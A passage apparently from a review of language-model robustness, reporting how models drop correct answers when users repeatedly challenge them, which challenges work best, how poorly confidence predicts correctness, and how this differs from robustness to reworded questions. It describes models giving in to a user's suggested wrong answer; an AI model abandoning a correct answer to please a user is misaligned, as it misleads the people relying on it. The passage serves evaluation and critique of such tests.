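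Suggesting a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective challenge for every model, while claiming to be an expert was generally the least effective. The models' confidence hardly predicted whether they were right, with an AUROC of 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Reminding models how confident they had been had worked as a defence for older models, but it failed for these.

This test measures persistence, which is different from resistance to altered text. The question doesn't change, and the model has already answered it correctly. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score, even though it would also reject valid corrections. A fairer test would include questions that the model first got wrong, with a user who suggests the right answer.

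A model that handles reworded questions well may not stay steady under repeated challenge. In *Brittlebench*, rewording the questions lowered GPT-5's score more than Claude Opus 4.5's. But under repeated challenge, Claude-4.5 was the least steady of the nine models, and GPT-5.1 was among the steadiest. The model versions and settings differ, so this comparison is only suggestive, but a developer who needs both kinds of robustness should test for each.
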